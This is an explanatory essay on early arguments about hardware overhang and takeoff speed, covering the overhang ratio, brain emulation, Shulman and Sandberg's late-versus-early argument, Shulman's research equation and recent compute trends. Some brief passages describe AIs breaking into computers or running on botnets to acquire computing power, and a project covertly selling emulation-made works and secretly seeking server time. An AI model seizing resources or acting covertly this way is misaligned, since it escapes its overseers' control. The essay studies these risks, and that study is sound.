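# Early arguments about speeding up AI or computer hardware to avoid a hardware overhang, 2008 to 2016

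## What a hardware overhang is, and who was writing about it

A hardware overhang exists when computers are already much more powerful than an advanced AI system requires by the time anyone works out how to program one. Many machines could then run the first working program, and a single AI could be copied thousands of times. Between about 2008 and 2016, a small group of writers worried about such an abrupt arrival and asked how to prepare for it or prevent it. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and the researchers Carl Shulman, Anders Sandberg and Gwern Branwen. One option was to build AI sooner, before so much spare computing power accumulated. Another was to slow progress in computer chips. Some of the writers also considered a rival technology, copying human brains into software. They could not test any of these ideas because nobody had the software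 yet.

### The ratio

The idea comes down to a fraction:

overhang = (computing power available when the software arrives) ÷ (computing power that one human-level system needs)

Suppose one human-level system needs 10¹⁶ operations per second. If the best computer its developers can afford when they finish the program performs 10¹⁶, the ratio is 1, and they can run only one copy at human speed. If their computer performs 10¹⁹, the ratio is 1,000. They can run a thousand copies at human speed or, if the work divides up well enough, one copy that thinks a thousand times faster and does a year of thinking in under nine hours. They can also run a combination, such as ten copies at a hundred times human speed.

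Running more copies of an AI is easier than making one AI think faster, because copies need only more machines. Extra speed depends on how well a single AI's thinking can be split across many processors. Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, noted that gains in computing were coming increasingly from parallel processors, which might not make a single mind faster. But the brain is also highly parallel, and Sotala took this as a sign that general intelligence can be split up well.

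The top of the fraction doesn't specify whose computers count. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), a short reference page from a research group that studies AI forecasting, counts whatever hardware people could divert to the new system, which may be far more than the developers own. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, described two ways for copies to spread over the world's machines. Owners could keep buying computing time for more copies until the next one would earn less than it costs to run, or the AIs could break into computers. So the ratio might be 1 for the laboratory's computers and many thousands for the world's. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, suggested that AIs could quickly outnumber people and might think thousands or millions of times faster. The essay doesn't calculate the hardware this would take, but for AIs to outnumber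 people and think even a thousand times faster, the world's computers would need roughly seven trillion times the power of one human-speed system.

The denominator, the amount of computing a human-level AI would need, was even less certain. Nobody knew it, so these writers borrowed estimates for the human brain. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) gave two: about 10¹⁴ operations per second from the roboticist Hans Moravec and about 10¹⁷ from Bostrom. The fastest supercomputer of November 2012 performed 10¹⁶. With the right program, it could have run a hundred human-level systems by Moravec's estimate but not even one by Bostrom's. However, the supercomputer figure counts a different kind of operation, and Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that no reliable conversion exists. In his 2010 paper, Sotala had given Moravec's estimate as 10¹¹,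 a thousand times lower, and imagined an AI doing twenty-five years of thinking in about eight seconds. With the later figure, the same thinking would take a little over two hours.

The computing power AI needs can also fall without any new chip. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, defines the term as what happens when new algorithms use existing computers far more efficiently. Its example, from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, is a benchmark problem in production planning that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms contributed a factor of 43,000. If an AI program's algorithms improved by that much, the same hardware could run 43,000 copies of it instead of one.

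A participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* objected to the idea of a hardware overhang. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, the group's guide to the chapter on the speed of the transition, the participant argued that if more computing helps, developers will already have used it for earlier, weaker systems, leaving little to exploit when an AI reaches the human level. Another participant replied that the weaker systems might be unable to use the extra hardware at all, but conceded that someone would then have to explain why ability should jump so suddenly. A large overhang therefore requires many years of chip progress and decisive software that is a real break with what came before, or at least that nobody thought the earlier versions worth the money.

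### Moore's law, takeoff and emulation

These writers usually attributed the build-up of spare computing power to Moore's law, the long-running trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They used the name loosely for the falling price of computing in general. Under such a trend, the size of the overhang depends on how late the software is. If the software arrives *T* years after an affordable computer could first have run it, and affordable computing power doubles every *d* years, the power available is 2^(T/d) times what the software needs. With a two-year doubling time and software that is twenty years late, that is about 1,000 times.

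*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. In *Superintelligence 6*'s summary of his scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Other authors made a similar distinction between "soft" and "hard" takeoffs but drew the line elsewhere. Sotala and Yampolskiy called a takeoff hard if it took a few years or less, because even a few years might be too short for society to react. All these terms describe how long a takeoff lasts, not when it begins, so a takeoff could start soon and still be slow. Much of the debate was about whether starting later makes takeoff faster.

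An *intelligence explosion* is one way for a takeoff to be fast. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965 to describe what might happen once machines become better than people at designing machines. Each generation might build a more intelligent successor, leaving human ability far behind. Many of these authors called the resulting transformation the *singularity*. A hardware overhang, by contrast, is a one-time stock of machines that would allow many copies of the first AI, even if that AI never improved itself. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore listed the hardware overhang and the intelligence explosion as separate routes to a hard takeoff, along with a third in which AIs design faster and faster computers. They added that several of these could happen together and reinforce one another.

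*Whole brain emulation* means scanning a particular human brain in great detail and running a model of it on a computer. The resulting emulation, or "em", would in principle think as the original person did. Shulman (2010) wrote in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that many scientists expected emulations close enough to the original to replace human labor in almost every part of the economy, and that anyone who has an emulation can copy it cheaply because it is software. An overhang would therefore matter for emulations in the same way as for AI. Unlike AI programmers, who have to discover how intelligence works, a team emulating a brain hopes that copying its parts faithfully will be enough. For that it needs good scanners, good models of neurons and a very large computer.

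### Where the term came from

The earliest documented use of the term is in Yudkowsky (2008). *Hard Takeoff* mentions a "subtler sort of hardware overhang" as if readers already knew the plainer sort, so the term may well be older. The subtler sort concerned speed. A processor of the time performed two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times. Yudkowsky suspected that the brain's parallelism mostly makes up for its neurons' slowness, and that a well-designed program on a mid-sized cluster could think much faster than a person even with less total computing power. A commenter called this patently false and insisted that the parallelism does useful computation. If Yudkowsky was right, the ratio defined above understates the overhang, because it counts total operations and ignores how quickly they can be done one after another.

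The term took on its usual meaning in October 2010. The day after Shulman and Sandberg gave a talk at a European conference on computing and philosophy, Sandberg summarized it in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). The post uses "hardware overhang" to mean hardware that has grown far past the human-equivalent level by the time researchers build the AI, and connects this to an argument that late AI would arrive more abruptly than early AI. Sotala's paper for the same conference made the related point, without using the term, that the further hardware advances before digital minds exist, the greater their advantage over people will be when they appear.

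The idea then spread through talks and survey articles. In January 2011 Salamon and Bostrom described it in a short abstract, citing Shulman and Sandberg, again without naming it. That April Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, warned a London audience of a "massive hardware overhang". Wood (2011), in *Future technology*, reported Tallinn's reasoning that every year without the right algorithm is another year of Moore's law, so the first AI will probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needs. By the time Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published a full chapter in 2012, under nearly the same title as the 2011 abstract, the idea had the name "computing overhang". Muehlhauser and Bostrom kept that term in their 2014 essay, while Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, from the same year, used "hardware overhang". The two terms mean the same thing, and Sotala and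 Yampolskiy used both within a few paragraphs.

The meaning of "overhang" has changed since these early texts. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a later post by a writer who had met several incompatible definitions, proposes, as the best candidate, defining an overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. That definition concerns the computing power used to make a system, while the early texts were about the power needed to run one that already exists.

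### The people and the places they wrote

Most of this discussion took place on two blogs and in two small institutes. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, both posted on the blog Overcoming Bias in the late 2000s. LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009, grew out of it. Late in 2008 the two men argued for weeks about how AI would arrive, before an audience of thousands, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay by one of those readers. Hanson expected a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people contributing inventions over decades or longer. Yudkowsky expected one system to improve itself very rapidly. Brain emulation was part of the debate from the start. The collected posts of Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues include Hanson's "Emulations Go Foom" ("foom"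 was the group's word for a very fast takeoff) and two replies on emulation by Shulman.

Yudkowsky, Shulman and Salamon worked at the Singularity Institute, a California nonprofit where Muehlhauser became executive director. It took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Sandberg worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist with a large personal website, belonged to neither institute and wrote about whether anyone could deliberately slow progress in chips.

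They read drafts of one another's work, wrote papers together across the two institutes and cited the same few sources, so five texts from this circle calling an overhang likely are closer to one opinion than to five independent ones. Hanson is a useful exception because he knew the arguments well and was not persuaded that one project would race ahead of the rest of the world.

### Three things to speed up or slow down

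"Speeding up AI" can mean at least three things here: developing the software sooner, emulating brains sooner, or making computers cheaper sooner. The right advice about one can be the opposite of the right advice about another.

Two changes that both look like faster progress toward AI can have opposite effects on the overhang. In the earlier case, the software comes twenty years late, when computers have 1,000 times the power it needs. If researchers find it ten years sooner, that ratio drops to about 32. If the software arrives on the original date but chipmakers shorten the doubling time from two years to eighteen months over the same twenty years, the ratio rises to about 10,000.

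This holds only if AI is *software-limited*, meaning that missing ideas hold it back. If it is *hardware-limited*, developers have the ideas but lack a machine big enough to run the program. Faster chips then make the first AI arrive sooner but leave the ratio close to 1, because developers run it as soon as they can afford a single copy. AI Impacts describes this case as one in which the first powerful systems are very expensive and so stay rare. Predicting what faster chips would do to the overhang therefore requires knowing which case holds.

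Sotala cited estimates that a biologically detailed brain emulation would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ operations per second. A computer performing 10¹⁹ operations per second, which could run a thousand of the AIs imagined above, could therefore run at most ten emulations, and possibly none. *Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's guide to a later chapter, mentions this inefficiency as one reason why emulations might bring a smaller overhang and a slower takeoff. But emulation depends on scanning, computing and modeling, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that the order in which these technologies mature affects how much warning people would get. Funding brain scanners and funding bigger computers both count as "speeding up emulation", but they may have opposite effects on the overhang.

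Sandberg's 2010 post discussed AI software, brain emulation and computer hardware separately. If AI seemed likely to arrive late and suddenly, Sandberg wrote, people could try to remove the obstacles to AI software now, which would presumably be very hard, or work harder on scanning and the neuroscience behind emulation. For hardware, Sandberg instead suggested deliberately slowing Moore's law, but doubted that anyone would want that. In 2014, Bostrom also judged that faster hardware progress would probably be bad.

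## Why AI that arrives late would find spare computers

Sandberg's suggestions, to speed up AI software or slow down hardware, depend on the claim that the later human-level AI arrives, the more abrupt its effects will be. Shulman and Sandberg argued for this claim in an eight-page conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). Sandberg called the argument "pretty general" and "maybe not too deep", and several later writers repeated it. His blog post promised a full paper, which seems never to have appeared. MIRI lists only the conference version among its publications. *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*, an independent catalog that runs to 2022, gives that version's length as about 2,400 words and lists no longer one.

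### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg began with an argument that other people had used to predict AI fairly soon. They found versions of it in the work of Moravec, of Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, and of the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge. Sandberg's post gives it in four steps, with illustrative dates:

1. Moore's law will make processors as powerful as a human brain cheap by about 2040.
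2. Given such processors, someone will work out the software for human-level AI in 30 years or less.
3. AI at that level will set off an intelligence explosion.
4. The explosion will therefore come by about 2070.

The abstract of the conference paper has tighter dates. It allows two decades for the software and puts human-level AI before 2060.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec argued that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to their developers, which implies that software would follow hardware closely. He expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter described a similar case made by optimists, that a single computer would match the brain within 20 to 30 years and software would "not lag far behind".

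Solomonoff's 1985 model concerned the third step. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains it as a toy model in which AIs take over the work of keeping Moore's law going. If the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the AIs then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The intervals keep halving, so they add up to four years, at which point computing speed in the model becomes infinite.

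Sandberg found the first step "pretty plausible" and was amazed at the optimism of the chip industry's latest roadmap. Critics usually attacked the second step. Sandberg cited the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers for the objection that people would not learn how to program an AI just by having an amazing computer. He found the third step moderately plausible, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and evolution had not shaped humans to be good at AI research.

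The critics used this objection against predictions that AI would come soon. Shulman and Sandberg took it seriously and asked what would happen to hardware while AI was delayed.

### What a billionfold gain in hardware had achieved

Much of the talk covered evidence on whether better hardware improves AI performance. In many areas Shulman and Sandberg found the link weak but real. Faster computers had brought impressive improvements in chess, computer vision and text processing, and had let researchers use larger datasets and evolve new algorithms automatically. The growth of the computer industry had also drawn more clever people into computer science. Still, better software often seemed to produce bigger jumps than better hardware. Since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machines had not become radically more intelligent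 to match.

Sandberg's explanation was that AI research has *serial bottlenecks*, steps that researchers must take one after another. AI needs new algorithms, and the insights behind them are rare. Researchers have to design an experiment, build it and wait for the results before they know what to try next. Hiring more people doesn't shorten this sequence much. Sandberg thought that 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten years, though the total work is the same. If so, progress will be slow and intermittent, and perhaps unpredictable. Later models of AI research include a milder version of this idea. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) assumes diminishing returns when more researchers work in parallel, and also accounts for the computing power that experiments need.

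The billionfold figure is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because much of the new power never reached AI programs. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, called the years from 1960 to 1990 "the long stall". AI laboratories bought more and cheaper computers, so the power available to a single program stayed at around a million instructions per second, which Moravec considered barely enough for an insect. That power began to rise only after 1990 and reached several hundred million instructions per second by 1997. A typical AI program therefore gained almost nothing from Moore's law during the first twenty of the forty years in Sandberg's comparison. Its lack of progress could equally have come from a lack of ideas or a lack of computing power.

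Chess was Moravec's main exception because its prestige attracted large computer companies and designers of special machines. This makes it a better test of what hardware can do. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy shows that computer chess ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. (A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win 64% of the time.) The post cites this as a reason to doubt that exponential inputs will produce an explosion of intelligence.

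*Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes that each significant increase in capability takes a doubling of resources, a general rule that fits the chess record. A billionfold gain is about thirty doublings, so under this rule it should have produced about thirty ordinary steps of progress, and serial bottlenecks would not be needed to explain why it had not produced more. The rule would also make an overhang less alarming, since 1,000 times the necessary computing power would make a single AI only ten steps cleverer. That limit would matter less if the AI's owners used the power to run copies, because a thousand copies can do a thousand jobs even if none is cleverer than the first.

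### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Sandberg assumed that an AI's "effective intelligence" is proportional to the amount of fast hardware running it. Owners might use the hardware to run the AI faster, give it greater intellectual power or run separate copies. Greater effective intelligence means a bigger and faster intelligence explosion, so the abruptness of the transition depends on how much hardware is available when the software first works.

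If AI is hardware-limited, the first human-level system will appear as soon as the largest project has enough computing power to run one copy. Sandberg imagined this project using the future counterpart of Google's servers or of Sequoia, a supercomputer that IBM was building for a US government laboratory. The project would have little computing power left for more copies, so it would have to wait for new hardware. The intelligence explosion would at first grow only as fast as Moore's law or whatever trend replaced it.

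If software is the bottleneck in AI, spare computing power accumulates while researchers search for the missing insight, and developers can use that power almost as soon as someone finds it. They may also have little warning, since the breakthrough would follow a long run of disappointments. Salamon (2011) wrote that most AI researchers of the time suspected software was the bottleneck.

An optimist about software should expect an early transition that starts gradually, and a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg added that it looked "hard to coherently argue for a late but smooth singularity". Anyone who expects AI to come late has to explain the delay. If the cause is a lack of ideas, hardware keeps improving in the meantime and an overhang builds up. If the cause is a lack of hardware, Moore's law should make enough available within a few decades, so the delay can't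 last very long.

This reasoning depends on chips continuing to improve and on human-level AI needing roughly as much computing power as people thought. If Moore's law stopped soon after computers reached the human-equivalent level, the software could arrive fifty years later, when computing power per dollar had hardly increased. If human-level AI needed a million times as much computing power as the estimates for the brain suggested, hardware would remain the limit for about another thirty years, assuming price-performance doubled every 18 months. AI would then arrive late with almost no spare computing power. The published estimates already differed by a factor of a thousand, so a large error was possible. A late transition could therefore be smooth, but only if one of these extra assumptions holds.

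Serial bottlenecks also make the sudden case harder to defend. If 10,000 human researchers can't do in one year what 1,000 can do in ten, then 10,000 copies of a human-level AI running at human speed can't do it either. Faster thinking would help more than extra copies, because an AI running a thousand times faster reaches the next idea sooner, but it would still have to wait for any experiment that takes a fixed amount of time. In 2011, Sandberg asked a mailing list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and suggested candidates including experiments, software complexity and available hardware. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* reproduces his list to rebut it.

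### What a delay of fifteen or thirty years does

Suppose that a large project's fixed budget buys just enough computing power for one human-level system in year 0, and that the amount it can buy doubles every 18 months.

| Year in which researchers find the software | Doublings since year 0 | Human-level systems the project can run |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 30 | 20 | about 1,000,000 |

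Each year of delay multiplies the ratio by about 1.6. Waiting from year 0 to year 1 therefore adds less than one copy, while waiting from year 29 to year 30 adds nearly 400,000. If the doubling time were three years, the ratio would be only 32 in year 15 and about 1,000 in year 30.

If computing power doubles every 18 months, the dates in the hardware argument imply a large overhang. Sandberg's version allows up to 30 years between cheap human-level processors and human-level AI, which is long enough for computing power to grow by a factor of a million. The two decades in the conference abstract are long enough for it to grow by a factor of about 10,000. So even people who used the argument to predict AI fairly soon should have expected a lot of spare computing power, unless the software came well before their deadline.

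Year 0 comes earlier for a buyer with a larger budget, so whether AI is "hardware-limited" depends on who is buying the hardware. Sandberg's 2040 was the date for a cheap human-level processor. A project able to spend a thousand times the price of that processor could have bought the same computing power ten doublings earlier, in 2025. If the software arrived in 2040, the project could run a thousand copies, while an ordinary buyer could run one.

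### Whether the spare power would be there to use

The example assumes that the first working program is about as efficient as later ones. Programmers usually get something to work before they make it fast, so the first human-level AI might waste most of its computing power. Better algorithms could then create an overhang without any new chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has recently fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a thousandfold saving takes between about one year and a little over three.

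The room to make AI more efficient may be very large. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, notes that a person runs on about as much power as a large light bulb, while a modern data center uses as much electricity as a small city. It describes a hypothetical AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power and is clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs. Soon afterward, a thousand AIs might be running thousands of times faster than people. Arriving early would then guarantee a low ratio of available to required computing power only at first. However, inefficiency could also make a late arrival less abrupt. If the first program that works in year 15 needs a thousand times as much computing power as a good version would, its developers can run only one copy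 at first, and the rest of the overhang appears as they improve the code.

The table assumes that developers can buy as many spare computers as their budget allows at the going price. *Superintelligence 6* summarizes Bostrom's view that a project might grow by orders of magnitude by buying more hardware, and that a rush of demand might raise prices and lead manufacturers to expand. Rising prices would make each extra copy cost more than the last, at least until the new factories opened, so a ratio calculated at today's prices would overstate what a buyer could get quickly.

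An AI might also earn money to buy its own computers, or steal computing power. The reading group participant who raised this possibility thought it would help only a "9 men in a basement" project, because a government effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would already have enormous resources. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* called it unlikely that an AI running on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, could devote more than 10% of its resources to basic research. Even so, 10% of a thousandfold overhang would be enough to run a hundred researchers instead of one.

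The reading group raised the more damaging objection that developers would already have used the extra hardware for weaker systems. One participant illustrated this with Bostrom's suggestion that a human-level AI able to read very fast could learn a great deal from the internet in a short time. The participant asked why such an AI would not already have read most of the internet while it was still fairly stupid and learning to read. Developers have since trained language models on much of the internet, long before the models could do most people's jobs. Developers would probably also use cheap computers before AI reached human level.

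If this objection is right, developers in the example may already be using their whole thousandfold gain by year 15 to run a large, inefficient system that is not quite at the human level. If the final insight adds the missing ability but the system still needs the whole machine, the ratio on arrival is 1. To get a ratio of 1,000, the insight must also let a human-level system run on a thousandth of the machine, which could happen if it came from a completely different approach. Another commenter in the group accepted that a single key insight might arrive after everything else was ready, but thought this rarely happened on a large scale in any technology and saw no reason to expect it of AI in particular.

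### The computers left over from training

Shulman and Sandberg's two cases concern the computing power needed to run an AI. A modern system also has to be trained, which means adjusting it repeatedly on huge amounts of data until it performs well. Training takes a fixed number of operations, while running the system takes a certain number every second for as long as it is in use. Finishing training in a few months takes a much larger computer than running one copy of the finished system, and that larger computer becomes free when training ends.

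If training takes *C* operations and the developer finishes it in *T* seconds, and if one copy at human speed then needs *r* operations per second, the training computer can run

number of copies = *C* ÷ (*T* × *r*)

For example, Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's model Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the training took 90 days, the computers averaged about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. If the same amount of training had produced a human-level system that needed 10¹⁶ operations per second, the illustrative figure used earlier, those computers could run about 6,400 copies of it. Had the developer spread the training over a longer period, it would have needed fewer computers, and they could run fewer copies.

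The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book uses this point against the idea that building AI early avoids an overhang. It argues that if computing power limits building AIs but not running them, a large amount of hardware becomes available once training is done. Similarly, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that soon after AI can automate AI research, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

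This undermines one half of Shulman and Sandberg's argument, that the transition would be gentler if AI were built as soon as the hardware was affordable. A project might start as soon as it can afford to, spend its entire budget on training and still end up with thousands of times the computing power needed to run one copy. Their reasoning works better for brain emulation, where the knowledge comes from the scanned brain and running the model is a much larger part of the cost. For a trained AI, the two kinds of overhang also multiply. If researchers discovered the training method fifteen years after they could first have afforded to use it, the same budget would buy a computer able to run more than six million copies instead of 6,400.

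The owner might not use all of the freed computers for copies, because customers may be waiting to use the system or the next training run may be about to begin. But the owner could run more copies if thousands of artificial researchers became worth more than those other uses.

### Which case AI has followed

AI since 2020 looks more like the hardware-limited case. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. Price-performance that doubles every 18 months grows only about 1.6-fold a year, so developers have been spending much more as well as buying better chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that computing accounted for most of AI companies' expenses, so they are not leaving cheap hardware idle while they wait for an idea. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls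 the progress of the last few years "rapid but largely steady", which does not fit a long disappointment followed by a single breakthrough. Moravec's view that AI improves as researchers get more computing power has also held up better than the record up to 2010 suggested it would.

But hardware has grown much faster than Sandberg's gradual case assumed. According to Epoch AI, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity for running *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks largely on their own, has grown faster still. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put its growth at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. Jason Li of Epoch AI calculated this from chip sales and an index of how well different chips run AI models. Counting operations per second would have missed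 nearly half of the proportional improvement, because newer chips are better at this kind of work than their operation counts suggest.

If capacity for running agents kept growing 4.6-fold a year, it would increase a thousandfold in about four and a half years, rather than the fifteen years in the example. At that pace, even a short delay could produce a large overhang, and an intelligence explosion that Sandberg described as "bounded by the growth of more hardware" could still be very fast.

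These figures measure total capacity, most of which is presumably used for other things. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computing power lies outside the top laboratories. Smaller developers use some of it for language models, and other likely uses include recommending content, generating images and video, and research in biology and robotics. A leading laboratory with a much more valuable system could try to outbid these users. But the computing power available to bid for may be shrinking relative to what the laboratories already have, since OpenAI and Anthropic increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that five companies held about 71% of AI computing power at the end of that year, so a laboratory looking for spare machines would have to deal with a few large owners, some of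 them its competitors.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a measure similar to the overhang ratio. Its "physical headroom" is the computing capacity that existing infrastructure can support, divided by the capacity a system requires when its software reaches the human level. The paper illustrates this with values of 8, 2 and 0.75. At 8, infrastructure stays ahead of the software. At 0.75, it can't support even the first human-level system, and developers have to wait for more chips, power and data centers. All three values are far smaller than the overhang ratios of 1,000 or 1,000,000 that follow a long software delay.

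A small amount of spare computing power would not guarantee a gradual transition. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out, developers can use improved software for AI research almost immediately, while hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction. Better software could therefore keep reducing the computing power each system needs, so more copies could run on the same machines. Shulman and Sandberg, by contrast, had expected that an early AI would have to wait for new hardware before it could run more copies.

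## How spare computers would speed up self-improvement

Spare computers lead to a fast takeoff if the copies running on them do AI research whose results let the same machines run more or better researchers. How far this loop goes depends on the amount of hardware and on how quickly further improvements become hard to find. Shulman expressed the loop as an equation in November 2008, in a reply to Hanson about brain emulations. The equation applies equally to any AI that can do the research needed to improve itself.

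### Shulman's equation

Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008) begins when an emulated engineer costs less to run than a human engineer earns. By then a billion-dollar project might employ thousands of people of very mixed ability. From that point it can copy its best emulated engineers and run them fast enough to catch up on unfamiliar fields, so what it lacks is computers, not experts. Shulman defined three quantities:

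- *s*, the stock of knowledge: the researcher-years people and emulations have already spent on improving the design
- *h*, the hardware base: the amount of computing hardware the project has
- *e*, efficiency: the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run

Efficiency depends on knowledge, so the project can run *h* · *e*(*s*) researchers, and each of them adds one researcher-year per year:

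ds/dt = h · e(s)

Shulman treated hardware as fixed in the short run. He argued that steady doubling would require *e* to have a very specific form, which would differ for each value of *h*. Improvement would be extremely slow with much less hardware, while ten times more would immediately cause an explosion of better software.

Shulman didn't choose a formula for *e*. A simple one to try is a power law:

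e(s) = c · s^r

Here *c* is a constant and *r* measures how much research improves efficiency. Each time knowledge doubles, efficiency doubles *r* times. Doubling knowledge therefore makes the emulations about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5, and four times as efficient if *r* is 2. Each doubling of knowledge then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

Suppose a project has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and can run 10,000 emulated researchers, so its knowledge initially grows at 100% a year.

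| r | First three doublings of knowledge | The same doublings with ten times the hardware |
|---:|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.9, 14.1 and 19.9 months | 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 months |
| 1 | 8.3, 8.3 and 8.3 months | 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 months |
| 2 | 6, 3 and 1.5 months | 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 months |

When *r* is below 1, knowledge keeps growing but each doubling takes longer. When *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and with *r* at 2 the formula reaches infinity after twelve months. In reality, some physical limit would stop the growth before then.

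Hardware multiplies the rate of research equally at every level of knowledge, so a project with ten times the hardware makes the same improvements in a tenth of the time. The extra hardware doesn't turn slowing growth into accelerating growth. This is true of any formula for *e*, not only a power law. Shulman's equation alone therefore doesn't support the claim that progress fizzles on a small hardware base and explodes on a large one. However, progress that takes thirty years on one cluster and three on another may look like a fizzle in the first case and an explosion in the second.

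### Where the hardware base makes the difference

The claim works better once the equation includes people. Shulman assumed that thousands of humans would still be making substantial progress when emulations became cheap enough to do the work. If *L* is the number of human researchers, then

ds/dt = L + h · e(s)

Better software raises only the second term. Emulated researchers outnumber humans once *h* · *e*(*s*) exceeds *L*. Under the power law, this happens when *s* passes (L / hc)^(1/r). If *r* is 1, ten times the hardware reduces the knowledge needed to a tenth.

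Without emulations, a project with 1,000 human researchers, 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and an *r* of 1 would need ten years to double its knowledge.

| Emulated researchers at the start | Extra research effort if efficiency doubles | Time until knowledge doubles |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1% | 9.9 years |
| 100 | 9% | 8.7 years |
| 1,000 | 50% | 4.1 years |
| 10,000 | 91% | 8 months |
| 100,000 | 99% | 25 days |

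Shulman similarly reasoned that a software improvement adds little to the total research effort when the hardware base is small, and diminishing returns may cancel out that gain. With a large hardware base, doubling efficiency nearly doubles the effort.

However, the table assumes that 100,000 researchers get a hundred times as much done as 1,000, which is doubtful given the serial bottlenecks that Sandberg described. By Davidson and Houlden's central estimate, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel makes software progress only about 1.2 times as fast. At that rate, a thousandfold overhang used entirely to run more copies would speed up research about eightfold. If the spare machines also provided a thousand times as much computing power for experiments, the same formula gives a speed-up of about 63-fold. Davidson and Houlden also estimate that thirty times as many researchers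 would raise the pace 2.8-fold, compared with 5.5-fold if researchers instead thought thirty times as fast.

Shulman suggested several ways a project could get the hardware. A government could give it a large fraction of the country's server farms, enough to run many millions of emulations at human speed. A private firm could have its emulations write music, games and books, sell these works online without saying who made them, and spend the income on computing. It could also secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who had server time to offer. Shulman thought a government would seize any firm it caught doing this.

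Some of Shulman's examples needed much more hardware. In a comment to Hanson, Shulman asked what a million emulations could achieve in a month if each thought a thousand times faster than a person. Together they would need a billion times the computing power of one emulation at human speed. If computing power doubled every 18 months, a billionfold increase would take about 45 years.

### Rivals and leaks

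In *Emulations Go Foom* (2008), which appeared on the same day as Shulman's post, Hanson predicted that dozens of groups would race to emulate a brain once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade, and others would learn from their mistakes. Hanson couldn't imagine many different ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals could copy the first success quickly and the leader would be at most about a year ahead.

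The leader's next task would be to make its emulations cheaper. Hanson expected gains of several orders of magnitude to come easily, because the first emulations would probably copy the brain in more detail than necessary. Further gains would quickly become hard to find and would come mostly from many small improvements. The world economy would settle into a faster rate of growth. The leading nation might dominate as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution, but it would not take over the world.

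In terms of Shulman's equation, Hanson expected *r* to start high and then fall, and he expected *s* to spread between projects. If every project soon learns what the others know, they all have the same efficiency, and the pace of research depends on their combined hardware. A hardware overhang would then speed up the whole industry without giving one project a large lead. Useful innovations spread easily between firms, whereas Hanson thought humans had pulled so far ahead of other animals because such innovations could hardly spread from one species to another.

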